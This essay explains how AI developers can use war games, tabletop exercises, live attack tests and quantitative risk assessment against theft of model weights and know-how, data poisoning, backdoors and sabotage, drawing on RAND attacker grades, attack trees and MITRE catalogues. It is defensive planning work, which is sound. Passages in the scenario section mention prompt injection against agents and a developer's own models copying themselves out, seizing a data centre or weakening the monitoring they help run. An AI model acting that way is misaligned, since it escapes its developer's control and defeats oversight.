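# War games and quantitative risk assessment for threats to AI systems and their networks

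## What is being protected, and what war games and risk assessments are

War games and quantitative risk assessments help people judge how an organisation might be harmed, and how likely the harm is, when there are few past cases to count. In a war game, people play the sides in a conflict, make decisions and face the consequences in an invented scenario. In a quantitative risk assessment, analysts list harmful events, give each a probability and a measure of damage, and state how uncertain the figures are. Armed forces and the nuclear industry developed much of the technique. Organisations that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems can apply it to theft, sabotage and dishonest employees. They can also test their networks by paying people to attack them.

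The American research organisation RAND (2024) knew of only one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irretrievably. That is too few to calculate a yearly rate, and a careful thief may go undetected.

### What an attacker may want or damage

The most obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are the product of everything that went into training, which is expensive. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now early models. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. The thief still needs computing power and the model's architecture (its structure before training), though the weights may reveal the architecture. It helps defenders that the weights of a leading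 model fill terabytes, so a copy leaving the network is easier to notice than a stolen document, and that most people who use a model never need to read its weights.

Neither advantage holds for research know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, such as a better training method or a way of cleaning data. It sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Stolen weights are a finished product that a thief can use at once. A stolen training method improves every later model the thief builds, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it, so which theft is worse depends on the thief.

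Training data is harder to rank. Developers often collect it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they never had exclusive control of much of it, though some collections contain private information such as medical records. Tampering may be the greater worry. An attacker can poison the data by planting examples that teach a model something its developer did not intend, or insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen signal. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points out that access controls and encryption do not deal with poisoned data, which has to be filtered out. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) identifies 31 classes of AI vulnerability, most of them fundamentally unlike ordinary software flaws.

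The computing cluster, the thousands of linked processors on which a developer trains and runs its models, also needs protection. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) lists disruption of training and live services among the risks, along with theft. The paper also discusses agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, often with access to accounts and code. An outsider can try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in text that it will read. An agent may also act against its developer's intentions without an outsider's involvement. The paper compares that case to an insider threat because the software itself is the adversary.

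These losses have no natural common unit. Operators can restart a stopped cluster, but they cannot recall copied weights, and a poisoned model may stay in service for months before anyone notices. Any assessment that ends in a single sum of money therefore depends on a judgement about how to compare these losses.

### Four methods, by what goes in and what comes out

| Method | What goes in | What people do | What comes out |
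|---|---|---|---|
| War game | A scenario, opposing teams with aims and resources, and a way of deciding outcomes | The teams make moves and a control team decides what each move achieves | A record of choices and of their consequences in the invented world |
| Tabletop exercise | A scenario and the people who would have to respond to it | The participants talk through their response and touch no real system | Gaps in plans, disputes over who decides, proposals |
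| Live attack test | A real or replica system, permission to attack it, and rules about what is off limits | Testers try to break in | A list of weaknesses, with counts of attempts, successes and detections |
| Quantitative risk assessment | Scenarios, probabilities and damage figures, from records, tests and experts | Analysts combine the figures | The chances of losses of different sizes, with a range of uncertainty |

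A tabletop exercise is the simplest kind of war game, conducted through discussion. More elaborate games depend heavily on adjudication, the step in which the control team decides what happens as a result of a move. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a US Air Force game of the 1990s in which three assessment teams ran computer models on both sides' moves and reported the outcomes they believed would have followed. The players' choices in such a game are evidence of how those people decide under pressure, but the outcomes are only as good as the assessors' models. A live attack test provides direct evidence of whether a defence worked, but it may reveal little about decision-making because the defenders may never have had to make a hard decision.

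The term "red team" causes confusion because it has several meanings. In a war game, the red team is the group of players who act as the attacker, against a blue team of defenders. In computer security, it is a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology definition reported by WTOP (2026). The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) also applies the term to devil's advocates who criticise a plan on paper. AI companies use it for testers who type requests into a model to provoke harmful answers. The AI and computer-security communities barely overlap. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on computer-security red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported scanning a network or exploiting ordinary software, and none of the security papers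 reported an attack on an AI component. A developer that says it has "red-teamed" a model may therefore not have tested the network that holds the weights.

### What risk and probability mean

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the definition that most quantitative work still starts from. A risk analysis, they wrote, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

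R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Take an invented AI company, the example developer, and three scenarios with figures chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Scenario, within one year | Probability | Damage | Probability of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders halt a training run | 10% | $10 million | 12.1% |
| A training method leaks to a rival | 2% | $100 million | 2.1% |
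| Poisoned data forces the developer to discard a finished model | 0.1% | $1 billion | 0.1% |

The last column is a running total of the probabilities, starting from the bottom row, and is valid only if the scenarios do not overlap. Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of this total against damage a risk curve.

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, as people often do. The table shows why. The halted training run and the discarded model both come to $1 million a year on average, yet the developer could pay for the halted run out of its budget and might not survive losing the model. The average is enough for an organisation that cares only about average losses, but one that fears ruin needs the curve.

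A familiar objection is that no list of scenarios is complete, and that the dangerous ones are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding an "other" category with its own probability. They noted that one piece of evidence about this category is always available, namely that no such event has happened yet. That evidence is useful for nuclear plants, because the industry gathers years of operation at many plants and would notice a meltdown. It is much less useful for an AI developer, which has a short history, may not notice a theft, and faces opponents who are actively looking for a route nobody has listed. Kaplan and Garrick argued more convincingly that every alternative course of action has the same gap, so the gap alone cannot count against any one of them.

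All of this depends on assigning probabilities to events that have never happened. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the share of repeated trials in which an event occurs, and "probability" for a degree of belief. To measure belief, they imagined a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone assigns an event a probability of 0.632 if they are exactly as confident that it will happen as that a blind draw will yield a coupon numbered 632 or lower. They did not consider such a belief mere opinion, and quoted the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two reasoners with the same total knowledge must assign the same probability. Real experts never have quite the same knowledge, so the principle is more useful as a reason to ask for their evidence than as a prediction that they will agree.

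A single probability can hide the difference between two kinds of uncertainty, which *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) illustrates with a die. If the die is well balanced, each face has a known chance of one in six, and only the result of the next throw is uncertain. This is aleatory uncertainty, or chance variation. If the die may be loaded, the chances themselves are unknown, and this lack of knowledge is epistemic uncertainty.

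The example repays some arithmetic. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the die is fair and that it is loaded so as to show a six half the time. The observer's probability of a six on the next throw is then

½ × 1/6 + ½ × 1/2 = 1/3

Yet over a long series of throws, the share of sixes will settle near one sixth or one half, not one third. If the first throw is a six, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, raises the probability that the die is loaded from 1/2 to (½ × ½) ÷ 1/3, which is 3/4. A few dozen throws would leave little doubt about whether the die is loaded, though the result of the next throw would still be a matter of chance.

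A developer that puts its yearly chance of a break-in at 2% may know its defences well and mean that about one such firm in fifty suffers a break-in each year. Or it may be unsure whether its defences are nearly perfect or hopeless, and have averaged the two possibilities. The developer could make quite different decisions in these two cases, because testing the defences would be very useful in the second. To distinguish them, Kaplan and Garrick proposed putting a probability distribution on the frequency itself and reporting, for instance, 90% confidence that the yearly frequency is no higher than 5%.

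### Where the methods came from

By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for staff who modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, with a blue team representing the United States, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). One of the longest-lived programmes began in the early 1970s, when the US Navy set up a group to look for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. The Defense Science Board credited the programme's survival partly to the group's access to details of the submarine programme and its freedom to criticise. The group could report directly to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management.

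Probabilistic risk analysis had a rougher start, as Thomas Wellock, historian of the American nuclear regulator, recounts in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*. Officials wanted to prove to the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, but no reactor had suffered the accident in question. A three-year, $3 million project that reported in 1975 therefore estimated these probabilities using fault trees, diagrams that break a failure down into combinations of smaller failures whose rates engineers can estimate. The executive summary presented the resulting low probabilities with far more confidence than the data allowed. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but attacked the summary's "soothing tones", and the Commission then disavowed the summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later, in 1979. The study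 had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. Its account of how accidents happen had held up better than its probability estimates, and regulators gradually took the method up again to find weak points.

RAND ran the first well-known war games about attacks on computer networks in the 1990s, under the label "The Day After". *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) traces the label to a 1983 television film about nuclear war. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports six runs between January and June 1995, in which senior officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries worked through a conflict with Iran over Saudi Arabia. The players agreed that someone in the White House should take charge. Molander and colleagues looked for a consensus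 on the size of the threat and found none. They recommended that the new leadership begin with a risk assessment, because they saw no sound basis for presidential decisions without one. AI companies have lately taken up the label. Lawson, who distrusts such scenarios as a way of frightening legislators, cites an October 2026 Axios report that the companies are rehearsing for the day after a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack.

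In June 1997 an American exercise called Eligible Receiver 97 combined a tabletop game with a real intrusion. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* explains that attacks on the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight cities took place only on the tabletop. They supplied events for a live attack in which a team led by the National Security Agency (NSA) broke into the computers of US Pacific Command. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) adds that the attackers played North Korea, Iran and Cuba, that they used equipment and tools anyone could obtain, and that role-players also hijacked a ship. The red team's chief targeting officer said that the defenders were on the run by the third day, when his team had used only about 30% of what it could have. The Pentagon created its first joint command for network defence the following year. The exercise was strong evidence that a skilled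 team with ordinary tools could get in, but it gave no indication of how often a hostile state would try.

### Why analysts combine the methods

In a war game about stealing the example developer's weights, the red team might ignore the firewall and approach a contractor who maintains the cluster, a route the security staff had never listed. The game would also make the blue team decide whether to halt an expensive training run on suspicion alone. But if the control team rules that the contractor's password gives access to the weights, that ruling is only a judgment. Testers can measure how often each step succeeds and how often anyone notices by trying the login, attempting to move from the office network to the cluster, and copying out a dummy file as large as the real one.

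Testing cannot measure some quantities either. Testers are unlikely to offer a real bribe, and their results cannot show how many foreign intelligence services are targeting the developer. For such gaps, Paté-Cornell allows surrogate data from similar systems and expert judgement, preferably from several experts who each keep to what they know. She also warns that test results are more informative the closer the test is to real conditions, so a success rate measured on a replica needs some adjustment for how the replica differs from the real system.

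Calculation joins the pieces, through a rule that Paté-Cornell calls essential to all such work:

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A)

The probability that an intruder gets in and copies the weights is the probability of getting in multiplied by the probability that an intruder already inside copies them. The second probability must assume the intruder is inside because the access used for the first step may help with the second. For example, a contractor's password that opens the office network may also open the cluster, making the weights far easier to copy than a separate test of the cluster would suggest. Analysts can vary the figure for each step within its range and see how much the total changes. If the total depends mainly on one poorly known step, that step is the one to test or play through next.

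## Choosing the assets, attackers and attack scenarios

An assessment should start from a decision that someone has to make, because the decision determines which facts are worth collecting. The example developer has to decide which defences to buy for the coming year. It has just trained a model whose weights fill a two-terabyte file, and its managers worry that a criminal group will copy the file and sell it. It would help them to ask how likely it is that, within one year, such a group will get a complete copy of the weights out of the company before anyone stops the transfer. Asking whether the company is "secure" would be too broad to help them choose defences.

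That wording fixes the asset, the attacker, the period and the loss, and changing any of them changes the answer. An alarm that goes off a week after the copy was taken counts as a failure here, because nobody can recall the file. Had the managers been planning a shielded building that takes three years to finish, they would need a figure for a longer period. A constant 2% chance each year comes to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, over three years. The right period also depends on how long the asset stays valuable, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its shelf life. Some research ideas give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may hold their value for years.

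RAND's estimates of what attackers can do describe a single operation, so they are not estimates of the chance of a theft in a year. If attackers make 20 independent attempts in a year, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

### Grading attackers and defences

Few developers can name the group that will attack them. RAND's five operational capacities let them describe an attacker by its resources instead.

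| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | A hobbyist's attempt |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | A professional's opportunistic attack |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | Organised crime, industrial espionage, a disgruntled employee |
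| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State infrastructure and legal cover | A standard operation by a leading intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State access built up over decades | A leading state's top priority |

The grades describe operations rather than organisations. The most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Whether the example developer faces OC4 or OC5 therefore depends on both a state's capability and how much it wants the developer's model.

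The staffing figures indicate an attacker's capability, but AI has made them harder to apply. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), attackers who use agents rely on the same techniques as before but work faster, against more organisations and along more varied paths. A lone criminal with good agents might therefore belong in OC3. The budgets need similar care at the top of the scale. States reuse tools they have already developed, so one more operation costs them much less than building the capability from nothing.

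RAND pairs each grade of attack with a security level. A system at SL3, for example, "can likely thwart" OC3 operations. RAND makes a weaker claim for the highest level, saying only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. RAND doesn't assign a percentage to "likely" in its definitions, so a developer cannot derive a probability of theft from its security level.

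Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice with commercial products. SL2 keeps weights on servers and off laptops, but its threat model leaves out insiders. SL3 addresses insiders by letting staff use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy, and by requiring two independent layers of security. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave storage. To protect know-how, SL5 requires staff to work in isolated facilities, with no remote work and possibly with living quarters on site. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its know-how.

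In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) guessed informally that most leading developers were then finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Thiergart co-leads a cross-industry group trying to make SL5 achievable.

### The attack vectors

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 attack vectors that could help someone steal model weights. The researchers included a vector if they had evidence of its use in a real attack, if a majority of experts thought it was emerging, or if several experts knew of secret cases. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the list to the theft of know-how and arrived at 44 vectors. Both lists have the same nine categories.

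| Category | Vectors against weights (2024) | Vectors against know-how (2026) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | Exploiting software that the company has not updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | 2 | Exploiting a flaw in the login system |
| Bypassing access controls | 3 | 2 | Finding a less protected copy |
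| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | Reconstructing a model from its answers |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Bribing an employee |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Eavesdropping |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 | Breaking into a building |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Compromising a vendor |
| Total | 38 | 44 | |

Six vectors on the later list are new: former employees, conversations that draw out secrets, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning data so that a model leaks information. The researchers also regrouped older vectors, so the totals partly reflect how finely they divided the list, and the change in its make-up is more informative. The first four categories, which cover conventional hacking, shrank from 15 vectors to 10, while human intelligence, unusual access and physical access together grew from 15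 to 25.

The shift occurs because model weights are much larger than a description of a training method. Suppose the example developer limits traffic out of its weight store to one megabyte per second. Copying two terabytes of weights would then take about 23 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. A 20-kilobyte description of a training method would take a fiftieth of a second over the same connection, and an engineer could also just remember it.

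Where an asset is kept matters as much as its size. If weights stay on servers, many attacks on laptops can't be used to steal them, but know-how is in researchers' heads and often on their own machines. Outsiders can even infer some methods from how a product behaves.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. This hinders AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. It can also fail in a new way if an internal coding assistant can read the whole codebase, because the assistant may reveal one team's secrets to another.

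### Attack trees and event trees

A real attack usually combines several vectors, and an attack tree shows which combinations would work. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and works backwards to the conditions that would achieve it. The attacker needs every branch below an AND gate but only one below an OR gate. Attack trees are the security version of the fault trees that nuclear engineers use. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends fault trees for AI risks.

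The example developer begins with an OC3 attacker and a deliberately simple tree:

- Enter the company network, using a stolen password OR a supplier's login OR a bribed employee
- AND reach the store of weights, using wider permissions OR a less protected copy OR the same bribed employee
- AND copy the weights out undetected, using a network transfer OR a removed storage device

Choosing one item from each line gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, but some contain unnecessary steps. A bribed employee who already has access to the store does not need a stolen password. Analysts look for the minimal cut sets, the successful combinations that would fail if any step were removed. An outsider has two ways in and two ways to reach the store, which makes four pairs, and the bribed employee, who covers both lines alone, is a fifth option. Each of the five can use either way out, so there are ten minimal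 cut sets.

Better password protection would affect only four of the ten attack paths, whereas stronger controls on copying data out would affect all ten, because every path includes that step. MITRE (2026), a non-profit American research organisation, used similar reasoning when it mapped the flow of attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to find the "chokepoint techniques" on which attackers rely. The number of paths through a step is only a guide to where to look, though, because one easy path can be more dangerous than nine difficult ones.

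The tree does not show when the defenders might notice. Analysts show that with an event tree, which runs forwards from a starting event and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. If the example developer starts from an OC3 group's decision to attack, the event tree has four possible endings: the defenders stop the group at the network, at the store or during the copying, or the group steals the weights. Touzet and colleagues note that engineers often use an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree to work out why each safeguard might fail.

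They also list the parts of a complete scenario: the threat that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where a barrier might work, and the final harm. "Hackers steal the model" has only the first and last of these. Analysts could assign it a probability, but they could not check which step the number depended on.

### The ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues

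Analysts who draw an attack tree from memory tend to include the attacks they know best. MITRE maintains two public catalogues that help them find others.

ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and MITRE (2026) describes it as "grounded in real-world observations". It sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (the aims at each stage of an attack) and techniques (ways of achieving them). Version 20 has been current since October 13, 2026. Its section on company networks contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The new entries include techniques aimed at AI systems, techniques that use AI, and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

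ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE created it because conventional security models miss some of the attack paths that AI introduces. Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, and 14 of them correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI. The example developer's path begins with Initial Access, passes through tactics such as Lateral Movement and Collection, and ends with Exfiltration. ATLAS also labels each technique "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", which helps users separate emerging threats from established ones.

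Analysts should record which version of a threat catalogue they used. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, 2026), but ATLAS 2026.07 still has the older tactic. ATLAS now has monthly releases, and one recent phase of work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. An assessment may therefore find more threats than it did the year before because the catalogue has grown, even if the danger hasn't changed.

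Neither catalogue gives the probability that anyone will use a technique against a particular company. ATT&CK also draws on observed attacks, so it is a better guide to what attackers have done than to what a well-funded state might do for the first time.

### Reducing the list to a few scenarios

Even a small attack tree has more paths than a team can study closely, so analysts group them. A sensible rule is to group two attacks if the same defences would stop both and the losses would be about the same. A supplier's stolen login and an employee's stolen password face the same defences, so the example developer treats them as one scenario. A tampered software update is a separate scenario because the company itself installs it behind those defences. The rule gives the developer five scenarios in all.

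| Scenario class | Where the attack starts | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by an outsider | No access, or a stolen login | Copied weights or know-how |
| Theft by an insider | Access that the company granted | Copied weights or know-how |
| Theft through a supplier's product | Software or equipment that the company installs | Copied weights or know-how |
| Sabotage by people | Any of the above | A corrupted model, or a halted cluster |
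| Intrusion by an AI agent | Permissions that the company gave the agent | Theft, sabotage or an attack on someone else's system |

The classes must not overlap, but an outsider who bribes an employee could fit in either of the first two rows. The developer therefore classifies attacks by the access the thief uses. This puts bribery attacks in the insider class and leaves eight minimal cut sets in the outsider scenario.

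RAND places insiders in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. This grouping makes sense for planning a budget, but the two need separate scenarios because a syndicate has ten professionals and no access, whereas a senior researcher may have little hacking skill and not need it. For attacks through suppliers, the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that attackers of every grade could tamper with the open-source software on which AI development depends, but that compromising hardware was much harder for OC1 and OC2.

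Sabotage needs its own analysis because both RAND studies concentrate on theft. For example, the 2024 list leaves out poisoned training data because it is unlikely to help anyone steal weights. ATLAS is more useful here, since its Impact tactic covers manipulating, interrupting and destroying AI systems. Thiergart expects sabotage to become more attractive as developers automate their research, because a rival that loses a few weeks might never recover. This forecast assumes that progress will accelerate sharply once AI does the research. There is a strong case for including sabotage even without that assumption, since slow, covert damage to a model could waste months of computing before anyone found the cause.

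The intruding AI agent is the worst fit for RAND's scale because it has no budget or staff, starts with real permissions, and may be more skilled than most human insiders. Thiergart warns that a developer's own models might try to copy themselves out or take control of a data centre. In 2026, agents under test reached real systems. Defenders also can't assume that their monitoring is reliable in this scenario, because an agent that helps run it may be able to weaken it.

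The developer should record why it left out each item and what would change its mind. It omits a military takeover of its building, which is on RAND's list, because no OC3 attacker could attempt one. RAND's experts considered eight of the 38 vectors likely to be feasible only for OC4 or OC5 attackers, and the developer would restore these if it learned that a foreign state was interested in its model. It omits the theft of know-how because this year's decision concerns the weights. Without this record, a reader who sees only the final probability might think it covers all three.

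Some omissions are attacks nobody on the team has imagined. RAND assumes that such attack vectors exist, and reports that most advanced state-backed intruders remain inside networks for years before anyone discovers them. Kaplan and Garrick's proposed "other" category should therefore have a probability above zero, probably with a wide range around it.

### Likely scenarios and worst cases

There is a good case for starting with likely attacks. Experts judged that even an OC1 amateur could use exposed passwords, exploit misconfigured systems, trick employees or make use of disgruntled former staff, mainly because these attacks depend on the defender's mistakes. Fixing these mistakes makes every grade of attacker work harder, and testers can check whether the fixes worked.

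However, past incidents are a poor guide to what is likely. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks using AI agents succeeded. Five cases are too few to justify planning for an 80% success rate, and failures may be undercounted because a failed attack can attract too little attention for anyone to establish that an agent was involved.

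Developers have reason to plan for worst cases because some losses are permanent and some defences are slow to build. The facilities and staff vetting that SL5 requires can take years to put in place, so a developer that waits until an OC5 attack looks likely will be too late. But it is always possible to imagine a worse attack, and preparing for extreme ones is expensive. Experts also disagree most about the most capable attackers. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked about measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, some people from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential against states. A developer that consults only one of these groups will probably choose scenarios that reflect only that group's view.

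Choosing scenarios by best guesses alone can also remove the wrong one. Suppose a halted training run would cost $20 million and has a yearly probability of 5%, with a plausible range of 3% to 8%. Suppose also that a state's theft of the weights would cost $1 billion, and that its yearly probability is estimated at 0.05% but might be as high as 1%. Using the best guesses, the expected yearly loss is $1 million for the halted run and $500,000 for the theft, so the theft looks less important. At the upper ends of the ranges, the losses are $1.6 million and $10 million. The theft deserves a closer look because so little is known about it, and the developer can still drop it later if better evidence lowers the upper figure.

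Touzet and colleagues found that five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, set fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable and estimate probabilities for the wider range of risks. The example developer does both. It will estimate the probability that an OC3 outsider enters the network, reaches the store and copies the weights out undetected, because RAND's experts agreed more closely about attackers up to OC3 than about states, and a hired team can reasonably imitate an OC3 group of ten professionals. For an OC5 operation, the developer has no estimate it would trust, so it requires that no single person be able to copy the weights. This rule would not stop such an operation, but the attackers could no longer succeed by bribing just one employee.

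## Designing and running the war game

A war game is well suited to studying human judgement under pressure, such as what the example developer's staff would do if they received one doubtful alert at two in the morning, during an expensive training run. The developer's attack tree shows how ten criminals might copy the company's weights, but doesn't cover how its staff would react.

### Writing the research question

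The US Naval War College has run war games for more than a century. As Burns explains in *War Gamers' Handbook*, its staff and the sponsor, the person who commissions the game, begin by writing down the problem, then the purpose of the game, its objectives and finally its research questions, each narrower than the last.

Sponsors often arrive with a solution already in mind. *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) therefore advises the game's director to ask the sponsor in person what they want, why they want it, why they don't already have it, and when they will leave their post. A sponsor's staff once told Downes-Martin what their chief's top priority was. He refused to continue until he had met the chief, who flatly contradicted them.

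Suppose the example developer's finance director sponsors the game and wants to know whether to pay for a night shift in the security team. When asked why the company doesn't have one, the finance director explains that the engineers oppose it because a night shift would have no authority to stop anything. The game's subject then changes from staffing to authority. The main research question becomes what makes the staff cut off access, and what makes them wait, when an outsider uses a contractor's valid login at night. A second question is how long they take to decide.

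*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study by the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) and the Naval War College, calls an objective "gameable" if a war game can realistically meet it. A game would be a poor way to find out, for example, how often criminals will attack the company, because the red team attacks whenever the organisers ask it to.

### Choosing a format and a form of adjudication

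| Format | How play moves forward | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar game | Participants discuss a situation, and a facilitator or expert panel describes what follows | It is quick and cheap, and exposes gaps in plans | Players may never have to commit to a decision |
| Matrix game | A player proposes an action and argues for its effect, opponents argue against it, and an umpire decides | It can handle actions that no rule covers, and everyone hears the reasoning | Results depend on how well the players know the subject and argue |
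| Rule-based game | Written rules, tables, dice or a computer model decide | The same move gets the same treatment each time, so analysts can compare runs | It takes longer to build, and the rules may not allow for an unexpected move |

A tabletop exercise is usually a seminar game. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College, whose essay Weuve and colleagues reprint, would not call many such events war games. He counts an event as a war game if its final report describes things that happened, such as plans, decisions and battles, rather than only things that people said. A seminar can meet this standard if the facilitator requires participants to make decisions, tells them the results and has them respond.

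Matrix games suit small groups and subjects so new that nobody knows what numbers to put into a model, according to CNA's Jeremy Sepinsky in *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022), the proceedings of a Naval War College forum. In a matrix game, the umpire may rule alone, take a vote, or turn the experts' estimates into odds and roll dice. Rule-based games take more time. Another speaker at the forum described a US Marine Corps system, which the Army also uses, in which each turn has ten steps and takes about six hours.

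Choosing a format partly means deciding how much freedom to give the umpires. Under rigid adjudication, they apply fixed rules, as in chess, which leaves less room for bias but adapts badly to surprises. Free adjudication is simpler and more flexible because umpires rely on their professional judgement, which Burns compares to judging an art show.

Free adjudication is least reliable on the problems where a developer is most tempted to use it. Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that the usual methods give unreliable results on novel problems with little data, partly because the supposedly impartial umpires are really the dominant players. Theft of model weights is such a problem. If three umpires believe that the monitoring works, the blue team will tend to catch the intruder, so the result will reflect the umpires' belief.

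Fixed rules do not remove the difficulty, because they depend on the assumptions of the people who wrote them. Rubel recalled a student game in which the air commanders kept complaining about a computer model's results. The staff eventually found that the model gave American tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night, an assumption that predated night-vision goggles. James Sterrett, in the foreword to *Forging Wargamers* (Bae, 2022), warns that players cannot learn from a computer's result if nobody understands how the computer produced it.

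The example developer uses semi-rigid adjudication, which mixes rules with judgement. It settles what it can from its own records, such as connection speeds, permissions and who is on call. For everything else, the players argue their case, three assessors each give a probability, and the control team rolls a die against the average. The umpires make their rulings out of the players' sight, because the blue team would learn what the red team was doing from an open discussion.

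### The teams

The cheapest design has only a blue team, and the control team reads the attacker's moves from a script. The developer pays for a live red team because a script contains only what its author thought of. Burns quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that nobody can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

The red team needs a reason to behave like criminals. Weuve and colleagues describe two ways of playing an enemy badly: assuming that the enemy thinks like one's own side, and rigidly following the accepted picture of how the enemy fights. The developer therefore hires two professional penetration testers and adds two of its own engineers from outside the security team. Their written brief gives them a buyer who will pay $3 million for a complete copy, a budget of $600,000, ten staff and four months, all within the limits of OC3. Every action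 uses money and time, and the team keeps any money it does not spend. It may use any route, wait, or give up. The control team does not announce which turn will be the last, because players who know the game is about to end may take risks that criminals who fear arrest would not.

The developer's own security staff should play the blue team. They know which alerts they usually ignore, whom they would call and whose permission they would seek, whereas a consultant would probably follow the written procedure. Seniority matters too. Weuve and colleagues think a former ambassador could reasonably play the US president in a game about NATO but a junior naval officer could not, because players tend to make decisions at the level they are used to. The night analyst and the manager who can halt training should therefore each play their own role.

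Sepinsky cautioned that the real decision-makers may choose differently outside the game. Players also behave differently when important people are watching. The developer keeps spectators out of the room and promises not to attribute remarks to individuals, because an analyst who fears for their job will follow the manual.

The control team consists of a director, three assessors who know the network but did not buy or build its defences, and a note-taker for each side. None of them has a second role during play.

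The developer compares two policies by running two blue teams from the same starting position. One works under the current rules, and the other has written authority to suspend a contractor's account without asking anyone. Burns and colleagues report that students at the Naval Postgraduate School used a similar design to compare play with and without a new undersea system. The results could still differ because the teams are made up of different people.

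### Setting what each side knows, and when

In an open game, all players have the same information, while in a closed game each side has only what it would realistically receive. The example developer needs a closed game because its question is about an ambiguous alert.

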